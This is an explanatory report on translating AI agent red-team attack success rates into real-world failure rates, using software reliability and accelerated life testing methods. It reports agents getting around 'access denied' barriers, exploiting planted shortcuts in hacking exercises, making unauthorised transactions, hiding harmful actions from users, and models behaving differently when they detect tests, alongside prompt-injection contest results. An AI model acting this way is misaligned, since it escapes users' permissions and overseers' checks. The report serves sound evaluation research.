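# Translating adversarial red-team failure rates into expected real-world failure rates for AI agents

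## What do a red-team failure rate and a deployment failure rate each measure?

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software tools, memory and outside data so that it can carry out a task over many steps. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, shop and sort email. Because an agent can act as well as write text, its failures can include actions, such as making a payment nobody approved or showing a medical record to the wrong patient.

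Red teaming means attacking an AI system to find out how it goes wrong. The attackers may be hired experts, members of the public competing for prizes, or other AI models. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that they varied widely. Some organisers gave testers half an hour and others two weeks, and the instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. Organisers commonly report the result as an attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the system does something it should not.

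A deployment failure rate counts failures per unit of real use, for example per 100,000 assistant turns or per completed task. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that, 35.2 times per 100,000 turns in real ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.4 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search.

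A developer deciding whether to release an agent wants to know its deployment failure rate. The developer can't measure that rate before release, and usually has an attack success rate instead.

### Two averages of one function

A demand, written x, is one complete request or task, and f(x) is the chance that the system fails on it. We use a chance because models sample their output and can respond differently to the same input. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) re-ran attacks that had succeeded and found that some failed the second time against the same model.

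In real use each demand x turns up with some probability p(x). (Software engineers call the list of demands and their probabilities an operational profile.) Testers pick demands with different probabilities, q(x). The two rates are then

deployment failure rate = Σ p(x) f(x)

red-team failure rate = Σ q(x) f(x)

where each sum runs over all possible demands.

In one of OpenAI's tests, every run starts just after an agent has met a barrier in its work, such as an "access denied" error, and the agent fails if it tries to get around the barrier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra failed in 19% of runs and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 64%. Suppose that Astra's 19% also held in deployment and that Astra never failed in any other way. If one real task in a thousand runs into a barrier, the deployment failure rate is 0.001 × 0.19, or 19 per 100,000 tasks. If one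 in a hundred does, the rate is 190 per 100,000. The test result would be 19% in either case, and it can't be used to estimate how common barriers are in real tasks, because the designers put one in every run.

q(x) depends on how the testers design the exercise, and small decisions shift it. Feffer and colleagues kept the attacking model, the attack method and the grader fixed and changed only the written instructions, in 45 versions adapted from five real exercises. Across 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models, attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named the target risk very loosely or very precisely than when their precision was intermediate. Success rates were also higher when the instructions gave examples of harm and lower when they defined it. The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker because those features varied only along with the rest of the five original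 texts, whereas the experimenters varied precision directly.

Sometimes the designers choose q(x) by looking at f(x). For example, OpenAI builds its Challenging Prompts test set from production conversations, focusing on cases that earlier models handled badly. It warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic.

A measured p(x) also covers only some kinds of use. The ChatGPT figure of 35.2 per 100,000 covers users who let OpenAI use their data for model improvement, and it excludes business accounts, API traffic, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with a file attached. It is a deployment failure rate for the remaining use, which includes little of what agents do.

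### The system under test and the system in use

The two formulas share the same f only if testers and users face the same system, and often they don't. OpenAI runs many of its safety tests without the surrounding safeguards, to check the model's own behaviour. For one set of simulated workplace tasks, it reported results with and without its confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and ask for approval that is on by default for users. The policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. For its successor, GPT-6 Astra, the overall rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Because the effect varies this much between models, there is no standard correction for safeguards.

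Even a single released model can have several deployment failure rates. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which changes f even though the software is the same.

The two rates can also differ in what they count as a failure. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, an attack generally succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it from the user in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. In roughly half of those, its reply also met the conditions for success, so its published attack success rate is 8.5%. A user would presumably count a harmful action as a failure even if the agent didn't hide it.

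### One competition, several failure rates

The choice of denominator can change the failure rate even more than the choice of grader. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on what was then the largest public red-teaming contest for agents. Between 8 March and 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked agents based on 22 models in 44 simulated deployment scenarios. They attacked either directly, by typing into the chat as a hostile user, or through indirect prompt injection, by hiding instructions in something the agent would read, such as an email or a log file. The $171,800 in prizes rewarded the number and speed of successful breaks, so participants had a strong incentive to look for demands with a high f(x).

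They made about 1.8 million attempts and caused over 62,000 policy violations. Zou and colleagues gave results on several bases:

| What was counted | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Policy violations | Attack attempts | about 3.4% |
| Policy violations | User sessions | 12.7% |
| Policy violations from direct attacks | User sessions with direct attacks | 5.7% |
| Policy violations from indirect injections | User sessions with indirect injections | 27.1% |
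| Behaviours elicited by one query from the selected attacks | Target behaviours | 20% to 60%, depending on the model |
| Behaviours elicited within ten such queries | Target behaviours | close to 100% for most models |

The "selected attacks" in the last two rows are a benchmark of 4,700 attacks. The organisers built it by taking up to five good attacks for each pairing of model and behaviour. They chose attacks that had already worked, so a high score is partly due to selection. Selection does not fully explain it, though, because the attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the contest.

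In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the same contest, Zou (2025) reported one violation in every 25 chats and a 100% success rate against all the agents. (His round totals, 60,000 violations in more than 2 million chats, come to fewer than one in 33.) The 100% rate is compatible with the much lower rate per chat because an agent counted as broken if anybody got through even once during the month.

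The contest on indirect injections has the same feature. Its 464 participants succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of 271,588 chats but 12.8% of 67,634 submissions. A submission is an attack that the participant chose to send for judging after seeing the agent's response. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, the lowest rate of the 13 models, but participants still found at least one working attack for 13 of its 37 target behaviours.

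Two identical percentages can therefore measure different things. OpenAI reported an 8.5% attack success rate for GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 attacks curated from contests of this type. This is the estimated chance, averaged over behaviours, that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds with safeguards on. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to work, the rate would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure is also 8.5%, but it is the share of single attempts that worked, from a crowd of mixed skill.

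### Repeated attempts

That last conversion uses a standard formula. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that succeeds on 3.4% of attempts has a 29% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 97% chance in a hundred. By the same formula, an agent that fails on 19 in 100,000 ordinary tasks has about a 17% chance of failing at least once in a thousand tasks.

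Independence between attempts is a strong assumption, and real attack data don't fit it. VentureBeat, reporting on Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, gave a 17.8% success rate for a single prompt injection against an agent operating a graphical interface without safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success at that rate would be 98% after twenty attempts and nearly 100% after two hundred. The observed rate after two hundred attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

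Differences between scenarios could explain this gap. Suppose half the scenarios are unbreakable and attacks on the other half succeed 35.6% of the time. The average success rate is 17.8%, but the attacker can never break more than half the scenarios, however many attempts they make. In general, if the chance of success θ varies from case to case, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − E[(1 − θ)^k], where E denotes the average over cases. This is never larger than the simple formula gives using the average θ. Other departures from the simple formula have the opposite effect. For example, attackers learn from their failures, so a later attempt may have a better chance than the first. Zou and colleagues suspected something similar with OpenAI's o3, which may have looked weaker because it joined their contest late.

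Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, studied this variation in language models answering harmful queries without agents' tools. They model θ with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of queries still unbroken after N attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α describes how many queries have θ close to 0. When α is small, some queries remain unbroken even after many attempts. The ranking of attacks or models can therefore change with the number of attempts, so an attack success rate is incomplete without that number. Against GPT-4.1-mini, for example, an attack that makes random changes to the text did worse than a rival called ADV-LLM at one attempt per query but better at fifteen.

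### When are two rates comparable?

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when it makes sense to compare attack success rates. They draw an analogy with medical trials, where the survival rate among patients is an estimate of the probability of survival in a wider population, which is what doctors care about. An attack success rate likewise estimates an underlying probability, which is undefined until someone specifies a threat model. They define a threat model as a criterion for success, a distribution over the attacker's goals, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information.

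They give two requirements that together suffice for a meaningful comparison. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Measurement validity means that each rate soundly measures its own underlying probability.

Their main example of incoherence concerns jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a chat model to comply with requests it should refuse. An earlier study reported that a new method succeeded on 89% of prompts and an established one on 31%. For the new method, the study sampled 392 responses per prompt and used a scoring model to pick the most promising, but it sampled only one response per prompt for the established method. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues then sampled Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times on each of a set of harmful prompts, with no jailbreak. At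 least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts, compared with a published 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. The graders were not identical, so the five-point gap means little, but much of these methods' apparent success could come from repeated sampling.

Measurements can be invalid even when the definitions match. One widely used set of 160 "harmful" prompts includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. The reviewers judged that compliance would clearly breach OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten prompts about political activities. Grading errors also distort results. In a constructed example, two systems with the same true success probability of 50% score 46% and 60% because the grader makes different errors on each.

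By this standard, an attack success rate and a deployment failure rate are not directly comparable, because they differ in the distribution of demands, in the conditions, and often in the criterion for failure. Chouldechova and colleagues do say that test rates would reflect real-world behaviour if the harmful prompts followed their distribution in actual interactions with a deployed system. In the notation above, that means setting q equal to p, at least for harmful requests.

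Their argument does not rule out conversion. Hours and miles are not comparable either, but a driver who knows the speed can convert between them. Here, knowing p(x) and how f changes between the test and real use plays the same role as knowing the speed.

### Mistakes, attacks and misbehaviour the model starts itself

How much of that knowledge we can obtain depends on the kind of failure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes, and structural risks that arise among many people and systems. A similar division is useful for failure rates if "misuse" also covers outsiders who hijack an agent for their own purposes.

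Mistakes happen in ordinary use, without an adversary, as when an agent misreads an instruction or edits the wrong one of two similar files. Because there is no adversary, the DeepMind researchers expect ordinary safety engineering, including testing, to reduce such risks drastically. The ordinary mix of tasks also doesn't shift toward the system's weak points, so a laboratory that has measured that mix, p(x), can hope to estimate the deployment failure rate by reweighting its test results to match.

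Attackers search for demands where the chance of failure, f(x), is high and then repeat them, so the frequency of each demand, p(x), comes to depend on f(x). A red team imitates this search, and its result is best read as the chance of failure given a certain kind of attack. Converting that into a deployment failure rate requires the frequency of real attacks, which a red team does not measure. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own figures, which they call an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. Their participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, and few real attackers would. The bound still gives limited assurance, because it applies to one attempt and leaves out most attacks that did harm without concealing it.

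The remaining kind is misbehaviour that neither a user nor an attacker asks for. OpenAI planted forbidden shortcuts around some extremely hard hacking exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra made no such attack. Figures from real use are far smaller. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that one group of unwanted actions, which Claude Mythos 5.1 took to finish the user's task, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The companies, models and definitions differ, so dividing one figure by the other would not give a conversion factor. For this kind of failure, the relevant part of p(x) is the frequency of tempting situations, such as blocked or impossible tasks. Test recognition is also a greater worry here than with plain mistakes, because a model that detects a test could hold back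 the behaviour under study.

These kinds of failure overlap in practice. OpenAI traced most misalignment in its internal coding traffic to over-eagerness and to overly permissive readings of what the user wanted, which are close to mistakes. Calling a test "adversarial" also doesn't establish which kind of failure it measures. OpenAI describes its workplace tests as intentionally adversarial, but they are hard because of ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, all of which an agent could meet on a normal working day.

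### What each rate is good for

Multiplying a deployment failure rate by the number of tasks gives the expected number of failures. At 19 failures per 100,000 tasks, ten million tasks would produce about 1,900 failures. A company or regulator that also knows how bad each failure is can weigh that number against the benefits. For some harms, the average rate is nearly all that matters. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-5.6*, writes that he cares little whether someone can trick a model into hateful statements so long as such outputs are rare in practice. That reasoning does not apply to an agent with access to a bank account, because one success may be enough for the attacker.

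An attack success rate is good for comparing models under fixed conditions. On the same curated injections, with 15 attempts per scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol had an estimated rate of 27.0% and GPT-6 Astra had 8.5%. This is good evidence that Astra resists those attacks better than Sol, however common they are in real traffic.

Much red teaming doesn't need a failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt from their criticism exercises that serve as an "existence proof", which aim to find examples of bad behaviour that nobody had anticipated. One working attack is enough to show that an agent's policy can fail, and the developer can start on a repair without knowing p(x). OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing on new models to check that old faults have not returned. A team looking for new failures benefits from making its test distribution q as unlike the deployment distribution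 p as it can, since most ordinary requests would reveal nothing.

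## How does software engineering get from tests to a failure rate in use?

To estimate the deployment failure rate, a tester can choose test cases in the same proportions as real use, so that q equals p. The share of tests that fail is then a direct estimate of the share of real demands that will fail. Software engineers call this operational testing or statistical testing. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a manual for suppliers to the European Space Agency, states that no other kind of testing directly supports estimates of reliability.

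Probabilities apply even to ordinary software, where a program that has failed on a particular input will fail on it again until someone fixes the fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Software Reliability and Dependability* that this is because nobody can predict which inputs will arrive or knows which untried inputs would cause a failure. For such a program f(x) is always 0 or 1, while for an agent it can also lie anywhere in between. The estimate works the same way for both, because a random sample of real tasks averages over f(x).

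### From a list of operations to a failure rate

The operational profile comes from the work of John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, and his colleagues. Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*, recalls that the original purpose was to make testing as realistic as possible, so that reliability measurements would reflect real use. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, set out a systematic way to build a profile and argued that developers should also divide their effort between functions according to use. Williams (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, a tutorial adapted from Musa's courses, gives five steps:

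1. Identify who or what can start an operation, including users, administrators, other systems and the software itself.
2. List the operations that each of them can start. An operation is a major task that returns control to the system when it ends.
3. Have experts check that the list is complete and that the operations differ substantially in the processing they need.
4. Estimate how often each operation occurs, from system logs, earlier releases or business data, or by guesswork if there is nothing better.
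5. Divide each rate by the total to get a probability.

The tutorial's running example is a call-forwarding service called Fone Follower. In a sample profile from Musa (1999), 18% of its operations are answered voice calls for subscribers without a pager, 17% are unanswered calls of the same kind, and 15% are fax calls. Products typically have between 20 and several hundred operations. Williams estimates that a profile takes about half an hour of staff time per operation.

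In the method described in *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989), testers then select cases in the profile's proportions and record the running time between failures. They continue until a statistical model shows, with the required confidence, that the failure rate has fallen to the target. In one example, testers had seen 98 failures in about 11 hours of processor time, while engineers corrected faults along the way. The model estimated the current rate at 0.85 failures per hour, with 95% confidence that it was no higher than 1.47.

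If testers choose cases strictly at random from the profile, the failure rate at the end of testing should match the rate in the field. In the example, the testers limited repetition because running near-identical cases again rarely reveals anything new, and this made failures come faster. Musa and Ackerman call this effect test compression and give the project a compression factor of two, so they expected the field rate to be half the test rate. A laboratory would like to have a similar conversion factor for red-team results, but this one corrects only for leaving out repeats. A red team searches for demands that are likely to fail, which distorts the rate in a different way and by an amount that depends on how good the search is.

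### Testing to find bugs

Most software testing is not operational. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) contrasts operational testing with "debug testing", in which testers look for failures so that developers can remove the causes. A debug tester picks inputs that seem likely to cause failures, such as extreme values, and pays little attention to how often those inputs come up in use.

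The two kinds of testing therefore measure different quantities. Frankl and colleagues define a failure mode's failure rate as the probability that a demand in ordinary use will trigger it, and its detection rate as the probability that a debug test will. When testers don't choose cases according to the operational profile, the chance of triggering a failure mode "bears no necessary relation to the failure probability in operational use". Red teaming is a form of debug testing, so an attack success rate is a detection rate.

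Some faults almost never cause failures in use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites Edward Adams's study of nine large IBM products. About a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

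Frankl and colleagues asked which kind of testing leaves software more reliable once developers have fixed everything the tests found. Suppose failure mode i has failure rate qᵢ and detection rate dᵢ. After T debug tests, the expected failure probability in use is

Σ qᵢ (1 − dᵢ)^T

because each mode still contributes its qᵢ only if all T tests missed it. For operational testing, dᵢ equals qᵢ.

In one of their constructed examples, a program has one large failure mode, which affects 1 in 100 demands, and five small ones, which affect 1 in 1,000 each. The total failure probability is 1.5%, and the developer wants to reduce it to 1%. A debug tester divides the possible inputs into six groups, one for each mode, and runs one test in each. Good intuition about the small modes gives this tester a 50% chance of exposing each of them, but the chance of exposing the large one is only 1%. The six tests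 have a 97% chance of finding at least one failure but only a 4.1% chance of reaching the target. Six operational tests have only a 9% chance of finding a failure but a 5.8% chance of reaching the target, because any of the six could hit the large mode. Testing can therefore find many failures while barely reducing the failure rate in use. In the extreme case, which the researchers call the "debugger's nightmare", testers keep finding and fixing problems that hardly any user would have met.

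Debug testing has the advantage in other cases. In a second example, it exposes the most important failure mode well but 19 lesser ones poorly. After 400 tests, the program fails slightly less often with debug testing (0.00226 failures per demand) than with operational testing (0.00250), but operational testing catches up at about 1,300 tests and is well ahead by 10,000. When a program already fails very rarely, operational tests find almost nothing, so only debug testing offers much hope of further improvement, though it still can't show how reliable the program has become. These results show that such outcomes are possible but not how common they are, because they come from a simplified model that assumes perfect repairs and testers who notice every failure.

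### Weighting the results by kind of task

A laboratory doesn't have to choose between a red team and a random sample of real tasks. It can divide tasks into groups, or strata, measure the failure rate in each, and weight the results by how common each group is in use. If stratum k makes up a share p_k of real tasks, and the agent fails on a fraction f_k of them, the deployment failure rate is

R = Σ p_k f_k

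An imaginary office agent handles three kinds of task. Some are routine, some leave it unclear what the agent has permission to do, and the rest contain hostile content, such as an email in which an attacker has planted instructions.

| Kind of task | Share of real tasks | Chance of failure | Failures per 100,000 real tasks | Share of red-team tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 98.9% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 10% |
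| Unclear permissions | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 30% |
| Hostile content | 0.1% | 1 in 5 | 20 | 60% |

Adding the fourth column gives R, which is about 22 failures per 100,000 tasks. The red team tests the same agent on the task mix in the last column. The failure rate in that test is 0.1 × 0.00001 + 0.3 × 0.001 + 0.6 × 0.2, or about 12%. That is roughly 550 times the deployment failure rate, although the agent's failure rate on each kind of task is the same in both settings.

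If instead only 0.01% of real tasks contain hostile content and routine work makes up the difference, R falls to about 0.4 in 10,000. The red team would still report 12%, now about 3,000 times the deployment failure rate. Changing the share of tasks with hostile content, which few laboratories are likely to know well, has changed the answer by a factor of more than five.

If a fraction δ of all tasks moves from stratum j to stratum k, R changes by δ(f_k − f_j), so the effect of an error in the profile is proportional to the gap between the two failure rates. Moving 0.09% of tasks from hostile to routine removes 18 failures per 100,000 tasks, while moving the same share from unclear permissions to routine removes less than 0.1. A laboratory could therefore get nearly the right total with a rough boundary between routine and unclear tasks, but it would need an accurate estimate of how many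 tasks contain hostile content.

The share of hostile tasks is hardest to measure when it is small. A random sample of 10,000 tasks would contain about ten hostile ones if the true share were 0.1%, and about one if it were 0.01%. Someone also has to identify which tasks are hostile. If an automatic classifier caught every hostile task but wrongly flagged one harmless task in a thousand, it would report a true share of 0.01% as about 0.11%.

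Stratifying does help measure the failure rates. In a random sample of 10,000 real tasks, the agent in the first version of the example would fail about twice, which is too few failures to estimate R precisely. Testers who build 1,000 hostile tasks can measure the 20% failure rate on those tasks to within about 2.5 percentage points, then multiply it by the hostile share of real tasks. The failure rate on routine tasks remains difficult to measure, since even 100,000 tests would produce only about one failure, and a run without any failures gives only an upper limit.

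### Evidence on errors in the profile

Musa (1994), in *Sensitivity of field failure intensity to operational profile errors*, examined how much a wrong operational profile affects the failure rate in the field. Chen, Mathur and Rego, in *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, simulated programs as random flow graphs and applied four models that estimate reliability from test results. They found that the error in the estimates grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile. In another case study, by contrast, the experimenters knew all of a program's faults beforehand and found that a wrong profile did not greatly reduce the models' predictive accuracy.

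The results may differ because the programs differed. When all of a program's operations fail at similar rates, f_k − f_j is small, and a wrong profile has little effect on the estimated failure rate. The office agent's failure rates differ by a factor of 20,000, so we shouldn't apply reassuring results from conventional software to it.

### The method applied to language models

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a more elaborate version of the stratified formula, called HIP-LLM. It defines a language model's reliability as the probability that the model completes n future tasks without failure under a given operational profile. If tasks are independent, that probability is (1 − R)^n. The office agent would have an 80% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without failure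 if 0.1% of them contained hostile content, and a 96% chance if 0.01% did.

HIP-LLM divides tasks into domains, such as coding and law, and divides each domain into subdomains, such as Python and C++. For every subdomain, the assessor records how many test tasks the model got right. The calculation then has three stages:

- It estimates a success probability for each subdomain, starting from a prior distribution that all the subdomains in a domain have in common. The results for C++ therefore influence the estimate for Python, especially if there are few Python tests. Results in one domain have no influence on another.
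- It averages the subdomains into a figure for each domain, and the domains into a figure for the whole model, with weights from the operational profile. This is the stratified formula applied twice, with successes in place of failures. The weights can themselves be uncertain.
- It repeats the calculation over a range of priors, since people may reasonably disagree about the right one, and reports upper and lower limits on the result.

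A coin toss illustrates the last stage. Suppose a coin lands heads three times in ten tosses, and the prior is equivalent to one to three imaginary heads and one to three imaginary tails. The estimated probability of heads is then between 4/14 (0.29) and 6/14 (0.43). The paper gives 0.31 to 0.38, which is too narrow for the priors it states. With thousands of tosses the range would almost vanish, but it rightly stays wide for a stratum with little data.

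Sharing information between subdomains could mislead a laboratory studying attacks. If it treated "email with hostile content" as a subdomain of email and had only a few tests of it, the many successes on ordinary email would raise the estimate of the agent's success rate on hostile email. Putting hostile content in its own domain would avoid this.

Zhao, who also worked on HIP-LLM, highlights one result from its experiments on benchmark datasets. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another, and changing only the assumed mix of the two substantially changed its estimated reliability. By simple weighting, GPT-4o would succeed on about 87% of a user's questions if 90% of them resembled the easier set, and on about 59% if 90% resembled the harder set. The chance of ten correct answers in a row would be 26% in the first case and 0.5% in the second. The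 mixes in the HIP-LLM experiment were illustrative and not measured from anyone's use. The experiment shows that the profile matters, but it doesn't test whether the method predicts failures after release.

HIP-LLM also assumes that each task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude agent workflows because memory and tool use can make one task's outcome depend on another's. Frankl and colleagues partly addressed this problem for interactive programs by counting the whole sequence of inputs since the last reset as a single test. That would suit an agent that starts every task afresh, but not one that keeps memory between tasks or one of several agents working together.

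### One model, many failure rates

Zhao's main argument is that a model's reliability is specific to a particular group of users. Two people can run the same program and see different failure rates because one triggers a fault more often than the other. They may also have different requirements, so that an answer one accepts is a failure for the other.

R for the office agent also depends on the user. For a user whose agent reads only internal documents, the share of tasks with hostile content might be 0.01%, and R would be about 4 per 100,000. Another user's agent might answer email from the public. If 1% of its tasks contained hostile content, and 1% still had unclear permissions, R would be about 200 per 100,000. A single published figure would be an average over users like these, weighted by how much each uses the agent, and could be badly wrong for both.

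Zhao proposes that developers make narrower claims. For example, a customer-support system that answers billing questions would be acceptable for one named group of customers if there were 95% confidence that serious failures occurred in fewer than 2.5% of billing-dispute conversations. The claim would apply to one version of the service for a limited time. The threshold is hypothetical, and Zhao presents the approach as a research programme that nobody has yet validated as a whole. He also separates reliability from security, which needs its own threat analysis. On that view, reliability methods alone are least able to handle the hostile stratum in the example.

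### When the stratified estimate goes wrong

Each f_k is an average over a stratum. It carries over from tests to use if all the tasks in the stratum are equally likely to fail, or if testers sample them in the proportions in which they occur in use. The first condition is hard to satisfy for language models. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning shifted LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Tasks that a person would put in the same stratum can therefore have very different failure rates. Zhao proposes estimating how often real users phrase a request in each way and averaging over the variants. Alternatively, a laboratory can split the strata more finely, but then it has more shares to estimate and fewer tests per stratum. Any list of strata for a general-purpose agent will be much coarser than Fone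 Follower's, because users can ask the agent for anything they can put into words, while Fone Follower's designers could list everything a caller was able to do.

The shares also have to stay the same between measurement and use. Operational profiles drift even for ordinary software, and agents' profiles may drift faster. People may give harder tasks and wider permissions to an agent that has worked well for them, which would move work out of the routine stratum. The hostile share could also rise, since attackers repeat what works. Zhao recommends dating each profile and deciding in advance which changes would trigger a new one.

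The remaining condition is that the red team's failures represent their stratum, which matters as much in the example as the hostile share does. The 20% failure rate came from attacks that the red team wrote. If most hostile content in real email is crude and works only 2% of the time, R falls from 2.2 to 0.4 in 10,000, the same as if hostile content were ten times rarer. A rate from a contest like Dziemian and colleagues' is probably too high for this purpose, because few real attackers see as much as the participants did. A red team's rate could also be too low, if real attackers use a method that the red team never tried. More tests of the same kind would make the 20% more precise without correcting either error. A sample of the hostile content that agents actually receive would help, because the laboratory could compare it with the red team's attacks and weight each attack by how often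 something like it occurs.

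## When does stress testing of physical products predict failures in the field?

A stratified estimate needs a share and a failure rate for every kind of task. It would be much simpler to divide the red team's failure rate by a known number to get the deployment failure rate. Manufacturers do something like this with accelerated life tests. They run a product under harsher conditions than in ordinary use, record how soon it fails, and convert the result into an expected life under normal conditions.

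Manufacturers need stress tests because good products take too long to fail in normal use. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a communications satellite whose builders have eight months to test components that must work for 10 or 15 years.

The simplest way to speed up a test is to use the product more often. One type of washing-machine bearing has a median life of 12 years if the machine does 8 loads a week. At 112 loads a week, which is 14 times as many, the median life falls to about 10 months. A typical bearing lasts about 5,000 loads in both cases. The ratio of the two lifetimes is the acceleration factor, AF, which Escobar and Meeker define by

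T(x) = T(use) / AF(x)

where T(x) is the time to failure under test conditions x, and T(use) is the time to failure in normal use. For the bearing, AF is 14. If a product fails at a constant rate, the same factor converts failure rates, so dividing the rate in the test by AF gives the rate in use.

Even this simple factor assumes that a bearing survives the same number of loads however quickly they follow one another. That isn't true of every product. A toaster that has no time to cool between uses builds up heat, which can change the number of uses it survives. Some photocopier parts last for more copies when the machine prints faster.

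### Using heat to speed up failure

More frequent use doesn't help with a product that already runs all the time, so engineers often raise the temperature instead. Many parts fail because of a slow chemical reaction, such as corrosion, and heat makes the reaction go faster. The Arrhenius equation, which dates from the 1880s, describes how the rate of a simple reaction depends on temperature. It gives an acceleration factor of

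AF = exp[Eₐ × 11,605 × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

where the temperatures are in kelvin and 11,605 comes from a physical constant. Eₐ is the activation energy, the minimum energy that the reaction needs, in electronvolts (eV). Reactions with a higher activation energy speed up more when the temperature rises.

Suppose an electronic part normally runs at 55°C (328.15 K) and engineers test it at 125°C (398.15 K). The term in round brackets is 0.000536, and multiplying it by 11,605 gives 6.22. If the activation energy is 0.7 eV, AF is exp(0.7 × 6.22), or about 78. A test of 1,000 hours then represents 78,000 hours of use, which is almost nine years. If the activation energy is 0.6 eV, AF is about 42, and the same test represents less than five years.

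The effect of such an error grows with the temperature gap. For a part that runs at 25°C and is tested at 125°C, *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, gives a factor of 133 if the activation energy is 0.5 eV and 17,597 if it is 1.0 eV. The factor also depends on the normal operating temperature. If the part in the first example runs at 45°C instead of 55°C, its factor at 0.7 eV more than doubles, to about 169.

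Engineers can estimate the activation energy by testing at several temperatures and measuring how quickly the product's life shortens as the temperature rises. They may also borrow a value from similar products, which is riskier. *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* (Thomas, 2015), a Sandia National Laboratories report, quotes the statistician Wayne Nelson's remark that acceleration factors are often "company tradition" whose origins people may have forgotten.

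Most real failures also involve more than one simple reaction. The Arrhenius equation can still work if one slow step controls the speed of the whole process. Escobar and Meeker call this a strong assumption that nobody can completely verify in most applications.

### Tests that estimate life and tests that find weaknesses

Escobar and Meeker distinguish between quantitative and qualitative accelerated tests, which have different purposes. In a quantitative test, engineers usually know beforehand which failure mode they are studying and have a model of how stress affects it. They use the model to estimate how long the product will last in normal use.

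Engineers use qualitative tests to find a product's weaknesses. In the best-known kind, the highly accelerated life test (HALT), they expose a few units to extreme temperatures, rapid heating and cooling, and strong vibration. When a unit breaks, they look for the root cause and decide whether to change the design. The stresses don't correspond to any known amount of ordinary use, and the product may change after the test, so engineers have no sound way to convert the number of failures into a failure rate in the field. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth Through Testing* (2015), written for the US Department of Defense, says that HALT results are not intended for assessing reliability. Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos list attempts to predict life from HALT among the pitfalls of accelerated testing.

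HALT's proponents disagree about whether it can measure reliability. Thomas quotes a book by Gregg Hobbs, one of the method's leading advocates, which says HALT is meant to improve reliability, not determine it. Harry McLean, who wrote another book on HALT, says the method does let engineers calculate a reliability number. He reports an "excellent correlation" between HALT results and the field but, according to Thomas, gives no further details and refers readers to patents. One such patent, *Method for estimating changes in product life resulting from HALT*, proposes estimating failure rates with a quadratic model of acceleration. A patent is not evidence that the estimates are accurate, and without published comparisons of HALT results and field failures, McLean's claim is weak evidence against the usual view.

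Engineers also disagree about how many of the weaknesses that HALT finds would matter to customers. Thomas recounts a case from Nelson's textbook in which an engineer ran a HALT experiment on a television transformer and found a new failure mode. Hundreds of thousands of the transformers were already in service. The manufacturer redesigned the transformer to remove the failure mode, but no transformer of the old design ever failed that way in use.

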